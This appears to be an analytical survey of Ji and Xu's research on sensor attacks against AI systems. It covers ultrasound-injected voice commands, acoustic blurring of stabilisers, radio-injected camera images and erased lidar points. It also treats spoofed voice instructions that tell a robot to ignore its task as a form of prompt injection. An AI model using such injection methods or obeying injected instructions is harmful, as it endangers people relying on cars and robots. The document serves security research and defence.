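# Xiaoyu Ji and Wenyuan Xu on untrusted sensors as a weak point of AI systems

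## The claim: AI systems trust their sensors too much

Sensor security is the branch of computer security that deals with sensors such as microphones, cameras, thermometers and gyroscopes. Most computer security begins only after a measurement has become data. Xiaoyu Ji and Wenyuan Xu, who lead research on sensors at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, China, think this is too late. An attacker with a loudspeaker, a laser or a radio transmitter can alter a measurement while it is still a voltage in a circuit, before any software can inspect it. An AI model in a vehicle may then process the altered measurement correctly and still reach a false conclusion about the road ahead.

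Their group, the Ubiquitous System Security Lab (USSLab), is part of the university's College of Electrical Engineering and works mainly on embedded computers and the internet of things. This partly explains why they argue more as electrical engineers than as AI researchers. Xu, who came to Zhejiang from the University of South Carolina in 2013, lists "diving into the analog world" among her interests. The group's DolphinAttack project, which won a best-paper award in 2017, used ultrasound, which people cannot hear, to send voice commands to phones and smart speakers. USSLab credits Xu and Ji with leading it. Both are named on the recent sensor papers in USSLab's *Peer-reviewed Conference Papers and Journal Papers*, so they largely share the position, though several of its clearest statements come from one of them alone or from Xu with someone else.

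### Between the stimulus and the model

In a microphone, sound pushes a membrane, and the transducer, the part of a sensor that turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal, produces a faint voltage that varies with the push. An amplifier enlarges the voltage, and a low-pass filter removes frequencies above the range the designer wanted. An analog-to-digital converter then samples the voltage at short, regular intervals and outputs each sample as a number. The signal reaches software only after these steps, when a speech-recognition model turns the numbers into words and a controller acts on them.

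Chen Yan, in *Analog Security of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a set of lecture slides from the same lab, gives each stage a transfer function, a rule that fixes the stage's output for any input. Write $T_1$ for the transducer, $T_2$ for the amplifier and filter, and $T_3$ for the converter. If $x$ is the true quantity, the processor receives

$$y = T_3(T_2(T_1(x)))$$

Software has $y$ and needs $x$, so it inverts the transfer function that the sensor's maker specified. This works only if $x$ was the only input. In Yan's diagram, an attacker can introduce two other kinds of input at every stage. Interfering inputs add to the original, as noise does, and modifying inputs change the transfer function, as heat can. In either case, the same calculation gives a wrong $x$, and $y$ may contain no sign of the error.

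"Trust" is shorthand for a choice that designers make, often without noticing, to treat sensor readings as accurate. In AI, that choice is built into the form of the training data. Ji's *物联网安全* ("Internet of Things Security"), a course from 2026, describes supervised learning, the standard way to train a classifier, as starting from pairs of an input and its correct label. Training then adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures the gap between the model's answers and the labels. The loss doesn't account for how the input was produced. In a moving car, the model treats a new image just as it treated the training images, as a picture of what is there. Older control software is built on the same assumption. A drone's flight program stores the gyroscope's output as a signed integer, which looks the same whether the drone rotated or a loudspeaker shook the gyroscope.

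### Three ways to make a car misread a stop sign

Suppose that a car's camera faces a stop sign and the car's software reports a speed-limit sign. Three quite different attacks can produce this.

The attacker may alter the image after the camera has finished with it. The result is a digital adversarial example, an adversarial example being an input altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model misreads it. Ji's course gives the attacker's problem in its usual form. For an image $I$ and a classifier $C$, find an altered image $I^*$ such that

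$$C(I^*) = \ell \neq C(I), \quad d(I^*, I) \le d_{max}$$

Here $\ell$ is the wrong label, $d$ measures how far apart two images are, and the cap $d_{max}$ keeps the change too small for a person to notice. In a famous example, adding a faint layer of calculated noise to a photograph of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon. This attack doesn't use the camera, so the attacker needs access to the image data.

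The attacker may instead alter the sign. A sticker with the right pattern is a physical adversarial example. So are the printed spectacle frames that Sharif and colleagues used to deceive a face-recognition system in 2016, which is another of Ji's teaching cases. A newer kind of attack needs no unusual pattern. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes research, under Alvaro Cardenas and Cihang Xie, in which plain text on a sign or poster enters a robot's perception system and takes effect as an instruction. In all these cases, the camera accurately records what is in front of it, but the model misinterprets the image.

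In signal injection, an attacker sends a physical signal at a sensor to make it report something false, without touching the file or the sign. In Poltergeist, an attack that Ji, Xu and co-authors published in 2021, sound shakes the small motion sensors that a camera uses to steady its picture. The stabiliser corrects for movement that never happened, which blurs the image. The sign still looks ordinary to a bystander, and the software still runs as written.

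A second camera beside the first would distinguish these cases. It would also record the sticker, but it would not record the smear unless the sound reached it too. Ji's slides show this comparison, with a sharp frame from a reference camera next to a blurred frame from the camera under attack.

The lab's own vocabulary is looser. Yan separates stickers on objects, changes to digital pixels and attacks on the sensor, but Ji classes signal injection as a physical-world adversarial example, alongside printed patches. His category of injected signals even includes projecting a pattern onto the target object, although any nearby camera would record that pattern faithfully. The grouping makes sense for studying model errors, since a crafted input causes the error in every case. But it obscures whether the sensor's measurement was true, which is what matters for an argument about trust.

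The formula includes the cap $d_{max}$ because a human might look at the altered image. Nobody normally looks at the frames a robot's camera sends to its model, so an attacker who targets the sensor doesn't have to stay within the cap. Research on digital adversarial examples usually considers only a small neighbourhood of $I$. A badly smeared frame can lie far outside it, so a model's robustness within that neighbourhood doesn't guarantee that it will handle the frame correctly.

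### From embedded devices to AI

Kevin Fu, then at the University of Michigan, and Xu set out the general position in February 2018. They used the term transduction attack for an attack that exploits the physics of a sensor to manipulate its output. In their diagnosis, the symptoms appear in software but the cause is in the hardware, so the usual tools, such as static analysis and fuzz testing, may find no fault in the program. Cryptography does not solve the problem either, because a digital signature can prove that a reading left a certain chip unaltered, but a secure processor will also sign a false reading. One of their photographs shows software displaying an impossible temperature of −1409 °F, some 527 kelvin below absolute zero. The reading came from a thermocouple (a temperature sensor made from two metals) under electromagnetic interference.

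Fu and Xu borrow from fault-tolerant design, which limits the damage when a component breaks. They say this approach falls short against attackers. Engineers can try to estimate the probability of ordinary faults, but an attacker chooses the errors and can wait until testing is over before causing them. Their main demand is therefore that a system stay trustworthy even when some of its components are not, and that software keep checking its sensors instead of accepting whatever they deliver.

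Ji and Xu acknowledge that checking sensor data is difficult. An algorithm at NOAA, the US weather and climate agency, once threw out genuine temperature readings from Alaska because it classed them as anomalies, with no attacker involved. A system that checks its sensors will sometimes reject accurate readings, so "too much trust" cannot mean that less trust is always better.

Little of the 2018 argument is about AI. Its examples include speech recognition, but also airbags and pacemakers, which need no machine learning to act on a false reading. These examples suggest that the weakness is general and older than the current interest in AI. The claim about AI in particular therefore needs its own evidence of what a false measurement does once a model has interpreted it.

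In August of the same year, Xu (2018) made the case to computer-security researchers in *Analogy Cyber Security*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in Baltimore. She described how electromagnetic interference can change an analog sensor's measurement and so disturb a closed loop, in which a controller repeatedly measures and acts. On one slide, Xu (2018) illustrated the problem with a thermocouple, which works from a voltage that is "not necessarily temperature".

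Xu made a broader version of this complaint in a talk for the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), probably in 2024, judging by the posts listed in the biography beside the abstract. She argued that existing categories of vulnerability may miss defects that arise where physical and digital systems meet, such as a sensor's accidental coupling to signals around it. She therefore wanted research on system security to shift "to encompass sensor vulnerabilities in the intelligence era", adding sensors to what the field already studies.

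*SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which Ji and Xu co-wrote and NDSS accepted for 2026, describes knowledge of sensor hardware flaws as fragmented. It proposes organising that knowledge around out-of-band vulnerability, the risk that arises when a sensor responds to signals its designers never meant it to measure, or leaks signals they never meant it to emit.

### Ji's three stages of AI security

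In a 2026 course, Ji divides AI security into three stages, each wider than the one before, and places sensors in the third. Classical AI security covers attacks on a model and its data: adversarial examples, poisoned training sets, hidden backdoors, and repeated queries that let an outsider copy the model or learn what was in its training data. Large-model security includes all of these and adds chatbot problems such as bias and, most importantly, prompt injection, in which an attacker uses malicious instructions to steer the model's output. Embodied AI security, which concerns AI that senses and acts through a physical body, includes the problems of both earlier stages and adds the sensors, the actuators (motors and other moving parts), the power supply, and "cross-domain" threats that pass between the physical world and the digital one.

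The history is less tidy than the stages suggest. Poltergeist dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and Ji teaches it both among the classical attacks and in connection with robots. It targeted the camera of a self-driving car, which is already an embodied system, so sensors were open to attack before robots acquired language models. The third stage does highlight the consequences of an attack, because an embodied system's output is a movement, and a wrong movement can injure someone.

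A definition that Ji's course quotes briefly offers a better argument for his broadening of AI security to include sensors. It describes AI as any device that perceives its environment and acts to achieve its goals as far as possible. If perception is part of what makes something an AI system, then the sensor is part of the system, and a security analysis that begins at the model's input omits it.

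The fullest account of what causes cross-domain threats is second-hand. *具身智能安全* ("Embodied AI Security"; Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports on a China Computer Federation meeting that Xu co-chaired, and paraphrases Ji's talk there. According to the report, Ji traced the threats to a mismatch in the mapping between the digital and physical domains. In terms of the sensing chain, the rule that takes software from $y$ back to $x$ no longer fits what happened in the hardware. The report describes the results as, roughly, "hallucination of the mind", meaning false beliefs and wrong decisions, and "loss of control of the flesh", meaning abnormal or dangerous movement.

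In that account, a typical attack sends a crafted sound, light or electromagnetic signal through a sensor, an actuator or the power supply, exploits a weakness in the algorithm, and harms the machine or its surroundings. Yan likewise contrasts simple attacks, which use a flaw in either the sensor or the model, with attacks that use both. An injected blur only has to distort the image enough to change the classifier's label, and a more robust classifier would require more distortion.

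Ji and Xu's criticism of work on model robustness is that a robust model is only part of a defence. Ji still teaches adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data, and offers Poltergeist's blurred pictures as a case for it. Lu and colleagues recorded a consensus in favour of both robust algorithms and protection of sensors and actuators. Other speakers at the meeting focused on different problems, such as the opacity of large models and their alignment with human values. Ji said there that he preferred protection built in at the design stage to protection added later, without dismissing the latter.

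How much the model can help depends on how good the forgery is. Suppose a sensor produces the same reading $y$ for an empty road as it does for a blocked road under attack. A model that receives only $y$ must give the same answer both times, and no further training can change that, because $y$ contains nothing to distinguish the two roads. The defense then has to come from the sensor's hardware or from another sensor that the attacker has not reached. A cruder attack leaves blur, stripes or noise in the data, and a model can learn to cope with those, or at least to raise an alarm.

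## Physical theory: why a sensor can report what is not there

A microphone's data sheet describes its response to audible sound. It rarely mentions that the membrane also moves under ultrasound, or that the wiring can pick up radio waves. Xiao and colleagues build their theory on these undocumented responses. In their model, each component of a sensor has an intended mapping from an input $x$ to an output $y$:

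$$y = f(x)$$

For a microphone, $x$ is sound between 20 Hz and 20 kHz. Because real materials and circuits are imperfect, the component has other mappings too. The out-of-range response, $f'(x)$, is its response to a signal of the right physical kind but the wrong strength or frequency, such as ultrasound. (The prime marks a second function, not a derivative.) The cross-field input, $g_2(z)$, is its response to a signal $z$ of the wrong physical kind, such as laser light on a microphone, and it adds to the intended output or distorts it. False readings come from these two mappings. The cross-field leak, $g_1(x)$, runs outwards. A wire carrying the signal $x$ also radiates it, and an eavesdropper with an antenna may recover it.

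### A table of energy conversions

To compare dissimilar attacks, Xiao and colleagues sort physical signals into seven kinds: acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical. They arrange the kinds in a 7 by 7 table, where each cell represents the conversion of one kind of energy into another. An injection attack is a path through the table that starts with the signal the attacker sends and must end in the electrical column, because a sensor can only digitise an electrical signal.

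Light Commands, an attack that Sugawara, Fu and others published in 2020, uses a laser beam whose brightness varies with the waveform of a spoken command. The light heats the microphone, the heat causes movement, and the movement produces a voltage. Only the last step is part of a microphone's normal operation, but the voltage still looks like speech.

The count of seven depends on how the kinds are grouped. Light, radiant heat and radio waves are all electromagnetic radiation, but Xiao and colleagues separate them because they travel and convert differently. In their component-by-component analysis, Xiao and colleagues merge the electrical, magnetic and electromagnetic kinds, which leaves five. The table is most useful for finding possible attacks, since an engineer can check for any cell whether a given component performs that conversion, even if nobody has attacked it that way. Heat is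 an obvious gap in the known attacks. Amplifiers drift with temperature, but Xiao and colleagues know of no attack that directly exploits this, since heat is hard to send over a distance or vary quickly.

### How ultrasound becomes an audible tone

Determining a sensor's final reading requires the mathematics of its components as well as a path through the table. Ji's course uses the example of a microphone that receives a 2 kHz tone, well within the range of speech, carried on a 22 kHz ultrasonic wave. The microphone's low-pass filter is meant to remove ultrasound, so the theory has to explain how the tone gets through.

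The attacker varies the strength of the 22 kHz wave, the carrier, in time with the tone. AM radio works the same way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, use a transmitted signal equivalent to

$$s_{in}(t) = \big(1 + \cos 2\pi f_m t\big)\cos 2\pi f_c t$$

where $f_m$ is the tone's frequency and $f_c$ the carrier's. A product of two cosines is always a sum of two others:

$$\cos a \cos b = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(a-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(a+b)$$

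Writing $c_{22}$ for a 22 kHz cosine wave, and so on, the transmitted signal is therefore

$$s_{in} = c_{22} + \tfrac{1}{2}c_{20} + \tfrac{1}{2}c_{24}$$

It has components at 20, 22 and 24 kHz and nothing at 2 kHz. If the microphone were perfectly linear, so that its output was a fixed multiple of its input, no 2 kHz tone would ever appear. Zhang and colleagues model a real microphone with an additional squared term:

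$$s_{out} = A\,s_{in} + B\,s_{in}^2$$

Squaring $s_{in}$ multiplies its components by one another. The products of the carrier with its two neighbours are

$$c_{22}c_{20} + c_{22}c_{24} = \tfrac{1}{2}(c_2 + c_{42}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(c_2 + c_{46}) = c_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}c_{42} + \tfrac{1}{2}c_{46}$$

This recreates the 2 kHz tone inside the microphone, with a strength set by $B$. The filter comes after this step and, as designed, removes the components at 42 and 46 kHz and passes the one at 2 kHz.

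The copy is imperfect because multiplying the 20 and 24 kHz components also produces a tone at 4 kHz, a quarter as strong as the one at 2 kHz, which the filter also passes. Zhang and colleagues do not list this tone among their output frequencies, but it follows from their equation.

Zhang and colleagues tested the prediction on two types of microphone, using a 20 kHz carrier, and found the 2 kHz tone in the output of both. Engineers already knew that amplifiers have a squared term, so the team measured the signal before it reached the preamplifier. This shows that at least some of the effect arises in the microphone itself.

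The square also limits the attacker. If the ultrasound reaching the microphone is half as strong, the recovered tone is only a quarter as strong, so the effect fades quickly with distance. Raising the power helps only up to a point, because loudspeakers and even air respond nonlinearly to intense ultrasound and can produce audible sound that gives the attack away.

### How sampling turns one frequency into another

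The analog-to-digital converter can also change a false signal's frequency, even without a squared term. It records the voltage only at intervals, and two waves of different frequencies can have the same values at those moments, an effect called aliasing. *WALNUT* (2017), a study of accelerometers by Trippel, Weisse, Xu and colleagues, gives a worked example.

Suppose a converter takes 1,500 samples a second of a 5 kHz wave. Between one sample and the next, the wave goes through $5000/1500 = 3\tfrac{1}{3}$ cycles. The samples contain no trace of the three whole cycles, only of the extra third. But a 500 Hz wave also advances by a third of a cycle between samples. For every whole number $n$,

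$$\cos\!\left(2\pi \cdot 5000 \cdot \tfrac{n}{1500}\right) = \cos\!\left(2\pi \cdot 500 \cdot \tfrac{n}{1500}\right)$$

so the two waves produce the same list of numbers. Xiao and colleagues give the general rule. At a sampling rate $f_s$, a signal at frequency $f$ appears at

$$f_a = |f - k f_s|, \quad k = \mathrm{round}(f/f_s)$$

Here $k = 3$ and $f_a = |5 - 4.5| = 0.5$ kHz. A 4.5 kHz wave completes exactly three cycles between samples, so every sample has the same value and the rapid vibration looks like a constant reading.

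To prevent aliasing, designers put a low-pass filter ahead of the converter. In this example it should block everything above 750 Hz, half the sampling rate. But no real filter has a perfectly sharp cutoff, so a strong enough signal can still get through. After sampling, a filter can't separate a 5 kHz signal from a 500 Hz one, because both produce identical samples.

### Resonance and saturation

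Sound gets into an accelerometer through resonance. The sensor contains a tiny mass on springs and infers acceleration from how far the mass moves. Sound at the mass's natural frequency pushes it in time with its own swing, so small pushes build into a large movement. In the model, this is a cross-field input:

$$g_2(z) = A\cos(\omega_a t + \phi)$$

with $\omega_a$ the frequency of the sound, $A$ the strength of the response and $\phi$ its phase. Trippel and colleagues shook an accelerometer while playing such a sound at it. The output was the sum of the real motion and the false one, as a simple additive model predicts.

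A component saturates when its input exceeds the most it can handle, $x_{max}$. Beyond that limit, its output stays constant, $f'(x) = c$. Intense light saturates an optical sensor because the sensor's material can release only a limited number of charge carriers. The sensor then outputs its maximum reading and no longer records the scene.

Saturation in an amplifier can also create a false reading that looks reasonable. For example, a vibration that alternates between +10 and −10 units has an average of zero, but if the amplifier can reach +10 and only −6, the average becomes +2. The low-pass filter removes the vibration and passes the average, so an accelerometer lying still on a table reports a steady acceleration.

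A leaky filter should make the readings fluctuate, while a clipping amplifier should shift them by a constant. Trippel and colleagues looked for both effects in 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. Under sound, the readings fluctuated in 15 models and shifted in 13, with many models showing both effects and three showing neither. The two units they tested of each model behaved alike, so an attacker could learn about one device by studying another of the same model. Most of the unaffected sensors were physically larger than the rest. Their immunity shows that resonance in principle does not guarantee a usable response to sound.

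### The attacker's signal in the equations

Ji's course adds the attacker's signal, stage by stage, to the same kind of chain of transfer functions that Yan's slides use. The formula goes back to Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security*, which Xu and Fu co-wrote. For a sensor with three stages it reads

$$y = f_3\big(f_2(f_1(x_1,\, n_1 + a'_1),\, n_2 + a'_2),\, n_3 + a'_3\big)$$

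Here $x_1$ is the true stimulus, $f_i$ is what stage $i$ does, and $n_i$ is the ordinary noise that enters there. Sensor engineers already used all of these. The addition is $a'_i$, the noise that an attacker injects at stage $i$. It comes from a physical signal $a_i$ through an accidental transfer function $h_i$:

$$a'_i = h_i(a_i)$$

When a microphone is in a silent room, $x_1$ is close to zero. An attacker sends a radio wave $a_2$ that carries a voice. The wire leading into the amplifier acts as an antenna, represented by $h_2$, and the amplifier's squared term, part of $f_2$, recovers the voice. The recording contains speech although the microphone's membrane never moves, so inspecting the transducer alone would miss the attack.

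Yan and colleagues call this arrangement a "chain of blind trust" because each electronic stage processes whatever signal it receives from the one before. Ji and Xu make a similar complaint about AI.

The equations also show that controlling a sensor's readings takes far more knowledge than making them useless. To produce a particular false reading, an attacker needs to know the stages' transfer functions reasonably well. Precise control also requires knowing the true signal $x_1$, because the false signal combines with it. That signal is easy to know in a silent room and much harder to know for a drone in gusty wind.

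Work from outside the group gives some support for dividing the problem this way. In *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) concluded that a system's vulnerability depends on how it receives and then digitises the hostile signal. Yan and colleagues likewise distinguish injecting a signal from shaping it into the desired measurement.

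### Lidar and the limits of "out-of-band"

Ji's course lists five kinds of weakness: transduction, transmission, processing, the link from sensing to AI computation, and missing authentication of returned signals. Most of the physics described so far concerns the first three. A resonating mass is a transduction weakness, a cable that picks up radio waves is a transmission weakness, and a clipping amplifier is a processing weakness. The link to AI computation concerns what a model infers from the resulting data, which can't be determined from the amplifier's equations.

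Missing authentication matters most for sensors that emit a signal and wait for its return, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. If an echo arrives 200 nanoseconds after the lidar emits a pulse, the light has travelled 60 metres there and back, so the object is 30 metres away. If an attacker's pulse reaches the receiver after 100 nanoseconds, the lidar can report an object at 15 metres where there is only air. The receiver has detected and timed the light correctly, so a lidar with flawless electronics would make the same mistake unless it could recognise its own pulses.

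Xiao and colleagues leave this kind of lidar spoofing out of their systematization because the false pulses are in-band, though Ji's course includes it. Leaving it out is reasonable for a theory of hardware imperfections, but the out-of-band model then covers only some of the ways a sensor can report what is not there. The model does cover other attacks on lidar, such as blinding the receiver with excessive light or injecting radio signals into its circuits.

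The boundary between in-band and out-of-band has also moved between papers. In 2020, Yan and colleagues defined "band" by frequency alone and counted lidar spoofing as an in-band transduction attack. On that definition, blinding a camera with bright visible light is in-band too. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), an independent survey, classes blinding a light sensor with a bright LED the same way. Xiao and colleagues instead treat an excessively strong signal as out-of-range and therefore out-of-band. Yan and Xu co-wrote both the 2020 paper and the later systematization, so the group has changed its own definition as well as differing from others. Counts of "out-of-band attacks" from different papers are comparable only if the papers define the term the same way.

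Fu and Xu had earlier borrowed a distinction from aircraft safety that avoids some of this trouble. Front-door interference enters through an antenna port, which is meant to receive signals, while back-door interference enters through wires and other parts. A false lidar pulse in effect comes through the front door, so better shielding of the circuits would not stop it.

### What standard tests miss

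The model explains why a sensor can pass its tests and still be vulnerable. Manufacturers check accuracy, sensitivity and linearity with in-band signals. These tests measure $f(x)$ over the intended range of $x$, but not $f'(x)$ or $g_2(z)$.

Electromagnetic compatibility tests check whether electronic equipment can operate amid radio interference, which is one cross-field input. But they cover specific frequency ranges, which Xiao and colleagues argue are too narrow for the signals an attacker might choose. A radio test also would not reveal that sound can shake a gyroscope. Testing a sensor before installation would miss any new resonances that mounting creates. System developers told Xiao and colleagues of vibration sensors that gave inaccurate readings at certain positions on a motherboard.

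An untested response is not necessarily dangerous. Xiao and colleagues consider a threat real only if the sensor can respond to the signal and the conversion is efficient enough to exploit. The table of energy conversions helps with the first requirement but provides little information about the second.

Xiao and colleagues give the example of radio interference with MEMS sensors, which have moving parts a few micrometres across. These sensors contain conductors, which could in principle convert electromagnetic energy into electrical energy, but ordinary radio interference rarely succeeds against them. Xiao and colleagues suppose that size is the reason. A conductor picks up a wave best when it is about a quarter of a wavelength long. For a 1 GHz radio wave that is 7.5 centimetres, a plausible length for a cable. A conductor 10 micrometres long would need a frequency of about 7.5 terahertz,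 far beyond ordinary radio equipment. They conclude that conventional compatibility testing at such frequencies is neither practical nor necessary for these parts.

Even if a MEMS microphone's internal structure is too small to pick up a radio wave, the longer wire between it and an amplifier can receive the wave well. Whether an attack works then depends on the accidental coupling, $h_i$, which varies with the device's layout. Researchers usually find it by trying one frequency after another. Jiang, Long and colleagues, including Ji and Xu, analysed more than 80 electromagnetic attacks and defences in *Security of Cyber-physical Systems Under Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks* (2026) and found that existing studies were often highly specific to one device. They propose a common model of how electromagnetic energy enters a circuit and alters its samples, so that researchers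 can do more than find vulnerable devices one at a time.

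## Experiments: what false signals do to AI perception

The physics explains how ultrasound can leave an audible tone in a recording, but it takes experiments to find out whether a speech recogniser will detect a command there. The results depend heavily on whether the injected signal forges plausible data, damages real data or removes it.

### Forged commands and objects

For DolphinAttack, Zhang and colleagues played inaudible commands to 16 types of device running seven speech-recognition systems, including phones, a smart speaker and a car. A trial counted as a success only if the recogniser's text matched the whole command. Even so, the attack worked on nearly every device. Its maximum range varied from 2 cm to 175 cm across devices.

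Much of that variation came from the hardware. Siri accepted commands from 175 cm away on an iPhone 4s but only from 4 cm on an iPhone 6s. Noise also lowered recognition rates. An Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time in an office, 80% of the time in café noise and 30% in street noise.

In the successful trials, the recogniser transcribed the recording correctly, but the system wrongly treated the recording as evidence that somebody had spoken. Training the recogniser to cope with distorted speech would not correct this error, and might even let it recognise injected commands from further away. A separate check on the speaker's identity can help, because replayed commands injected by ultrasound do not easily pass speaker verification, as Xiao and colleagues note.

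*GhostShot* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which Ji and Xu co-wrote, did something similar with pictures. CCD cameras, which are common in microscopes and industrial inspection, read out their pixels one after another, so a radio signal that changes strength at the right moments can draw a picture by brightening or darkening chosen pixels. The team demonstrated this on 15 commercial cameras. They injected images of cars and people into 60 dark scenes and ran the results through three object detectors, models that locate and label things in a picture. The detectors detected the false cars in 96.7% to 100% of cases and the false people in every case.

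The team also tried to make two fire detectors miss real fires and report fires that weren't there. The detectors normally scored between 77% and 83%, but under attack they scored between 15% and 21%. Half of the test images showed a fire, so random guessing would score about 50%. Scores so far below chance mean the attacker was steering the detectors' answers, not just confusing them.

These forgeries are impressive, but they were made under easy conditions. The antenna was 7 cm from the camera, inside a shielded chamber, and the camera faced a monitor that displayed the scenes. Ren and colleagues saw no similar effect in CMOS cameras, the type used in most consumer devices. Their results are strong evidence of how a detector responds to a good forgery, but much weaker evidence that the average phone is at risk.

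### Blurred and striped images

Poltergeist, the 2021 attack on image stabilisers, damages a real picture instead of drawing a new one. If sound makes the motion sensor report a rotation of speed $\omega$ while the shutter is open for a time $T$, the stabiliser smears the picture through an angle

$$\beta = \omega T$$

False accelerations blur images into straight or radial streaks. In *Poltergeist*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) built a model of this blur and searched for settings that would change a detector's output. The search needed only the detector's labels and confidence scores.

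The attacks were designed to hide an object, create a false one, or change an object's label. In simulations on 400 road photographs and five detectors, including one from Baidu's Apollo self-driving software, hiding succeeded in 100% of cases, creating in 87.9% and altering in 95.1%. The team then mounted a phone in a car as its camera, placed a loudspeaker about 10 cm from the phone and drove through a city at 20 to 30 km/h. Hiding still worked in 98.3% of frames, but the success rate fell to 43.7% for creating and 43.1% for altering.

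The difference between simulation and reality may not fully explain the fall, because the goals also differed. The simulated figures for creating and altering objects include any of several useful outcomes, such as the appearance of a person, a car or a bus. On the road, each attack had to produce one particular result, such as a truck. When simulated attacks had to create one particular object, they succeeded in only 17% to 46% of cases, depending on the detector and the photographs, and the road result falls within that range.

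The 1,800 frames in the road test also amount to fewer independent trials, because they came from 12 five-second videos in which neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Success varied between scenes, from 17% of frames for a truck in a city lane to 76% for a bus at a crossroads. The result for hiding is more secure, because success was above 95% in all four scenes. A blur can hide a car just by destroying its outline, but it needs a particular shape and position to create a truck.

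Radio interference can damage a picture on its way from the image sensor to the processor. In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues caused this kind of damage in eight off-the-shelf camera systems. When rows of pixels go missing, the processor misreads the colours of the rows that follow, and coloured stripes appear across the image.

In the 2025 paper *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, Liao, Yan and colleagues in Shenzhen and Hong Kong simulated these stripes on 10,000 road images to measure their effect on driving models. They tested three models, each of which detected vehicles and marked the drivable part of the road. With 13 to 20 stripes in the image, vehicle-detection accuracy fell by 56% to 71%, depending on the driving conditions, with the largest loss on highways. Accuracy on the drivable area fell by only 11% to 14%, but in one example the attacked model marked the oncoming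 lane as safe to drive in.

To check the simulation, Liao and colleagues compared it with 300 images from a real electromagnetic attack. Across a dozen detectors, they found no significant difference between the accuracy lost to simulated stripes and to real ones. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that there is no difference. Also, the camera under attack was re-photographing existing pictures of everyday scenes, not filming a road.

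The study is only partly independent of Ji and Xu. Its stripes follow the mechanism in *GlitchHiker*, and two of its authors, Youqian Zhang and Eugene Fu, had published with Xu in 2024. It adds evidence about how driving models respond to the stripes, but little about how easily an attacker could produce them.

### Erased lidar points

A lidar turns its laser echoes into a cloud of points, which a model uses to detect cars and pedestrians. In *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), another paper co-written by Ji and Xu, Jin, Jiang and colleagues aimed radio signals at five commercial lidars. Depending on the lidar and the signal, they could shift points, delete them, add false ones or switch the device off. They added more than 16,000 false points to one lidar's cloud, enough to surround the device with an imaginary wall.

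Shifting the points had little effect. The team could reliably introduce distance errors of up to 10 cm, so they simulated errors of that size on a standard driving dataset. Five detectors all kept at least 92% of their normal precision.

Deleting points was far more effective. One way is to exploit the lidar's fault protection. The device monitors its own temperature and supply voltage, and may discard its measurements if either seems dangerous. A false reading from an internal sensor can therefore blind a lidar whose laser and receiver are working normally.

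A car carrying the antenna drove close to a vehicle with a lidar and hid itself from the detector in 87.2% of 500 frames. An attack from the roadside, while the vehicle with the lidar was turning, succeeded in 83.5% of 200 frames. That vehicle stayed below 10 km/h, and the roadside attack worked within 4 metres. Switching a lidar off required an antenna within 30 to 50 cm. Jin and colleagues did not test a commercial self-driving car, which would have other sensors and safety systems.

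The detectors already tolerated the small distance errors, but training cannot make a detector robust enough to find a car whose points the lidar never delivered.

### Robots under attack

Vision-language-action (VLA) models turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Encoders convert the images and words into numbers, a language model combines them, and a decoder produces the movements. In *Phantom Menace* (2025), Lu, Chen and colleagues, including Ji and Xu, tested four such models against six attacks on cameras and two on microphones. They first simulated the attacks and then carried them out on a real robot arm.

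Some of the imitations began with physical recordings. For laser blinding, the team shone a laser into a camera, recorded the glare, and blended it into each simulated image $I$:

$$I_{attacked} = (1-\alpha)\,I + \alpha\,I_{laser}$$

The weight $\alpha$ was 0.1 for a weak attack, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.9 for a strong one. They treated projected patterns similarly. They wrote code to reproduce stripes, blur and "truncation", where other rows replace a missing part of the frame, based on earlier papers including *GlitchHiker* and *Poltergeist*.

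The simulated microphone attacks used no sound. To imitate jamming, the team replaced the user's instruction with the word "None". To imitate spoofing, they added a sentence telling the robot to ignore the instruction and stay still. The team therefore assumed that the injection would succeed and tested only what the model did next.

The attacks affected some models far more than others. On tasks that involve identical objects in different positions, even the weak ultrasound blur cut the success rate of a model called OpenVLA from 85% to 3%. Another model, pi0, normally completed 97% of the same tasks, and the medium version of each camera attack changed that rate by at most one percentage point. Lu and colleagues write that performance collapses in most scenarios, which fits OpenVLA much better than pi0.

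Spoofed speech, in effect a prompt injection delivered through a microphone, produced a different ranking. It reduced the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, to 7% on one group of tasks and zero on the other three, but barely affected a variant of pi0. OpenVLA-OFT has a component that helps it follow instructions more closely, which Lu and colleagues think made it easier to hijack.

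Jamming showed that some tasks hardly need an instruction. Without one, OpenVLA-OFT could still succeed 98% of the time when each scene suggested its own task, but only 10% of the time when the same scene allowed several goals.

The team ran the physical trials on a robot arm with two cameras and a microphone. They fine-tuned the models on an hour of demonstrations and tested them on picking up a block and placing it elsewhere, with ten attempts under each attack. The results for pi0 show how much success rates could differ between the simulator and the arm. The simulator figures are the lowest and highest success rates across four groups of tasks, with the camera attacks at their strong setting.

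| Attack on pi0 | Success in simulator | Success on real arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85–99% | 10/10 |
| Laser blinding | 24–78% | 0/10 |
| Projected light | 77–98% | 1/10 |
| Electromagnetic stripes | 81–99% | 6/10 |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 45–95% | 0/10 |
| Laser stripes | 40–96% | 3/10 |
| Ultrasound blur | 31–83% | 1/10 |
| Voice jamming | 5–28% | 0/10 |
| Voice spoofing | 57–92% | 9/10 |

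Lu and colleagues report "strong alignment" between the simulated and physical results. That is fair for the voice attacks, but not for the attacks on pi0's cameras. Projected light did pi0 almost no harm in the simulator, but with the real arm pi0 failed nine times out of ten. The physical task was different, and an hour of demonstrations may have left the models unusually fragile. Whatever the reason, a good score in this simulator is not evidence that a real robot will withstand the same attack.

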